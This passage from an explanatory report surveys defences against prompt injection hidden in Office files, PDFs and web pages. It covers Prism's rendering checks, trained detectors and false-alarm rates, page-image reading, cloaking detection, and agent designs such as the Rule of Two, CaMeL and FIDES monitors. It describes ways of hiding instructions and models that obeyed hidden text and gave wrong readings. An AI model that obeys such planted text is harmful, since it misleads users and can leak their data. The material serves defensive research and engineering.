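Li's program Prism works out what a person would see in an Office file, rather than looking for suspicious features. The Office standard specifies whether a run of text is hidden, whether a footer belongs on the page and how a number format displays a value. Prism can therefore drop the hidden "un", restore the pump's 80 psi limit and show a stored 1,000,000 as 1,000 without drawing the page. This takes about half a millisecond.

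The standard does not fully determine layout, so for floating text boxes and slides, Prism draws the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and has a model read both pictures. If the order differs between the pictures, Prism reports that it is uncertain. Nearly all presentations and about a fifth of Word files need this check, which takes about 12 seconds.

Li tested the fast part of Prism on 28 new documents, using three current models. The models gave the wrong reading in all 84 answers with ordinary extraction and in none with Prism's text. Li also used Prism as a checker on 193 ordinary files. It flagged five, several of which contained real differences, such as text outside the visible slide.

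Prism's fast part missed letters half a point high, and Li has not yet tested whether the slower part would catch them. Neither of the two drawing programs is Microsoft Office, so an Office user may see something different even when the two agree. A PDF version would be harder to build because a PDF font contains each letter's shape but doesn't reliably identify the letter.

### Detectors trained on examples

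A program can also learn to recognise hidden instructions from examples. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built a collection of 29,322 one-page PDFs for this purpose. They hid instructions in 9,774 of them, and the rest were clean files or harmless counterparts of the altered ones.

Their best detector combines features of the PDF's structure with the extracted text. It scored 0.960 on F1, a measure that combines precision (P, the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (R, the share of real cases found):

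F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The detector found 971 of the 973 hidden instructions in a set of 2,919 files that were not in its training data. It also flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, a false positive rate of 4 per cent.

A simpler model that used only the extracted text got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it relied on artificial phrases, including markers their own software had placed around each hidden instruction. Real attackers would not add those markers, so the score mostly showed that the model could recognise this particular collection.

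The researchers removed the markers from the combined detector's text. They kept all versions of a document together in either the training set or the test set, so the detector could not score well by recognising a page from training. When they retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, its score fell to 0.500, as it should if the correct labels contain real information. They also paired each injected file with its harmless counterpart, and the detector gave the injected file the higher score in all 973 pairs.

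These checks make the score of 0.960 more credible, but only for files like those in the collection. Models that used structure alone scored 0.502 and 0.651, and the first score was no better than with shuffled labels. The combined detector therefore probably depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, which an attacker can easily change. It also performed poorly on some ways of hiding text that were missing from its training. With acrostics, which spell out a message through letters in visible text, it gave the injected file the higher score in only 42 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

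### How rarity affects the alarms

As with cloaked pages, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common hidden prompts are. About 1 per cent of CVs contain them, while Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on about 8 web pages in a million. Suppose that all of these are hidden and that a detector catches every one.

| | 10,000 CVs | 1,000,000 web pages |
|---|---|---|
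| Hidden prompts found | 100 | 8 |
| False alarms at 0.092% | 9 | About 920 |
| False alarms at 4% | About 400 | About 40,000 |

At PhantomLint's false-alarm rate of 0.092 per cent, about 92 per cent of alarms on CVs would be correct, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of alarms on web pages. The detector is equally accurate on both. At the 4 per cent rate from the PDF collection, one in five alarms on CVs would be correct.

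Results in practice would be worse than the table suggests, because no detector catches everything. PhantomLint would miss most of the hidden text in CVs. Its false positive rate was measured on machine-learning papers and could be quite different for other documents.

The right response to an alarm depends on how many alarms there are and how many are false. A recruiter could check 109 flagged CVs by hand, and should, because rejecting them automatically would punish nine honest applicants. For web pages, a person would need about 31 hours to check 928 alarms at two minutes each, and would find only eight real cases. It would be more practical for software to remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest of the page. The user would then usually lose only a sentence or two to a false alarm.

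### Reading only the page image

A service can avoid much of the detection problem if it renders each page as an image and gives that to a model or OCR software, instead of extracting the text. White text, false ActualText and altered ToUnicode maps don't change the image, so they can't reach the model this way. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against split views in PDFs, if the service uses it every time.

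Li's tests of Notion, an application for notes and documents, show how much looking at the page can help. Notion lets users choose between several models, and each one began by extracting the text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from that text alone, and each gave the wrong reading in all 50 of its trials. Grok 4.6 also used a vision model to examine the rendered document and never gave the wrong reading. GLM-5.3 examined the rendered document only in the test with the pump manual's footer, the only test it passed.

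Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* says that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, runs OCR on every Word and PDF file, so it never receives hidden text. OCR should stop text like Elliott's three-point white type, but Murray's experience with nearly white letters contradicts the company's claim that OCR captures only what people can see. Shrinking a large page image can also reveal text that was invisible at full size.

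The main drawback of rendering a document as images for a vision model to read is cost. Li estimates that this costs about 100 times as much as extracting the text, and the difference grows with every page.

Converting a page to an image also loses information, such as the alternative text for a chart, the address behind a link, and the outline and heading labels that help software navigate a long document. OneOffTech reports that using the outline and heading labels in one project made the work about 50 per cent faster and cut token use by about 70 per cent. OCR can also misread characters, which matters for account numbers and product codes. Some electronic invoices carry an attached data file with the exact amounts, which software can read without interpreting the page. An attacker could put a false total there too, so a service that uses the file should check it against the page.

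Cost can also lead a service to stop using images for long documents, as Gemini's web chat seems to do. None of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps worked there in files of up to 80 pages, but 21 did at 120 pages. Those 21 were all three overrides, all eleven kinds of hidden text, one of the three reading-order gaps and six of the eight font gaps. Only 12 gaps worked on one-page files through Gemini's developer interface. A company that tested the web chat with short contracts would have concluded that it was safe, then lost the protection on its longest contracts, which people are least likely to check by hand. Google could use page images at every length, or at least tell users when the method changes.

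A service that receives both the text and the images could use the text for exact characters and the images to check it. Services that supply both to the model already do most of the processing this requires. But Liu and Ming's results for GPT-5.4 and Claude suggest that a model doesn't reliably compare the two unless the system requires it.

### What comparing two views cannot catch

Comparing a document's text with its image does not reveal an instruction that appears in both. Such an instruction might be in a footer, or on page 90 of a report that nobody reads in full. In *ResumeShield*, a test of defences for CV screening, every instruction that the detector missed had been left visible. Jay Barach, who ran the test, argues that applicants therefore face a dilemma, because they must either hide the instruction and risk detection or leave it where a recruiter who opens the CV can see it.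 This is reasonable, but the test used only 104 artificial CVs, and the instruction's visibility helps only if someone opens the CV.

Visible instructions may not look suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion and pretexts fraudsters use on people. For example, an email asking an assistant to forward a contract to the "new legal team" contains no hidden text and no stock attack phrase.

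Comparing views of a file also can't detect cloaking, because the text and image of a cloaked page can agree completely.

To detect cloaking, a tool has to fetch the page under at least two identities and compare the versions, as Invernizzi and colleagues did with Google's search results. *PhantomLint* cites a similar system by Duan and colleagues that compares a crawler's copy of a page with the one a visitor's browser received.

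An AI tool that checks for hidden content by fetching a page again under a second identity has to make that identity convincing. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six AI agents from human visitors and older crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy. A tool that changed only its user agent might therefore receive the same false page twice.

The user's own browser is a better source for the second copy. If the clerk already has a supplier's price list open, an assistant in the browser could compare it with the copy that the AI company's servers fetched. The comparison could expose any account details in the clerk's copy. It would also find many innocent differences, such as advertisements, local currencies and recent price changes. A useful comparison would check only the claims relevant to the question, in line with the consistency definition.

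Fetching a page under a second identity also conflicts with the wishes of publishers who want to know when AI tools visit. A disguised request could get around a site's refusal to serve AI tools. A tool could reduce this conflict by making the second request only after the site has served the first, and by using the second copy only as a check.

### Limiting what an agent can do

No detector catches everything, and according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the authority that a redirected agent still has "the decisive backstop".

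Lecture slides from UT Austin describe each attack as a combination of a source and a sink. The source is something an attacker can write, such as an email or web page, and the sink is something that can do harm, such as a command line or an outgoing message. Blocking either one stops the attack. An assistant that summarises emails has to read them, so its developer should concentrate on blocking the sink.

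Meta turns this idea into a simple rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and on ChatGPT's connection to Google Drive needed all three, so removing any one would have stopped the leak.

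Under this rule, if the clerk's agent reads invoices from strangers and can look up the company's accounts, it should not also be able to make payments. A separate step, with its own permissions, could make the payment after a person has reviewed it. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences, not all of them. An agent with only two of the properties could still delete files or give the clerk a false total.

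The rule also rules out some of the most useful agents, which need all three properties. More elaborate designs try to keep these agents safe by separating the planning from the reading. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contrasts such designs with simpler defences that only mark untrusted text and rely on the model to respect the marks. One of the designs is CaMeL. With a system of this kind, a request to email an invoice's total to a manager might work as follows:

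1. A planning component receives the clerk's request but not the invoice. It writes a fixed plan to read the file, find the total and send the total to the manager.
2. Another component reads the invoice and returns the total. It can't add steps to the plan.
3. A monitor checks each action against the plan before allowing it.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the accounts to a stranger, the plan has no step for doing so, and the monitor blocks any attempt. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a related system, FIDES, that labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy they are. FIDES checks the labels before any important action, so it can stop an agent from sending confidential data to an outside address.

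These designs protect much better against hidden instructions than against hidden claims. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* judges an agent by comparing it with an imaginary agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. This is a sensible test for instructions, but if the extracted text gives a false total of €12,000, the imaginary agent would also report that total to the manager, because doing so doesn't require it to obey anything.

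Permissions can't prevent every harmful action. *APEX* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorises an agent to answer an email using the messages in its thread, and an attacker controls only what the reply says. The user approved both the action and the source, but the result is still harmful.

For such cases, a person has to check the content as well as the action. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents narrow instructions, keep them logged out of accounts where possible and read confirmation requests carefully. Careful reading helps only if the request contains the right information. The clerk would approve "Send the total to your manager?" whatever the total was. If the request showed €12,000 beside a picture of the invoice, the clerk could see that the page shows €1,200.
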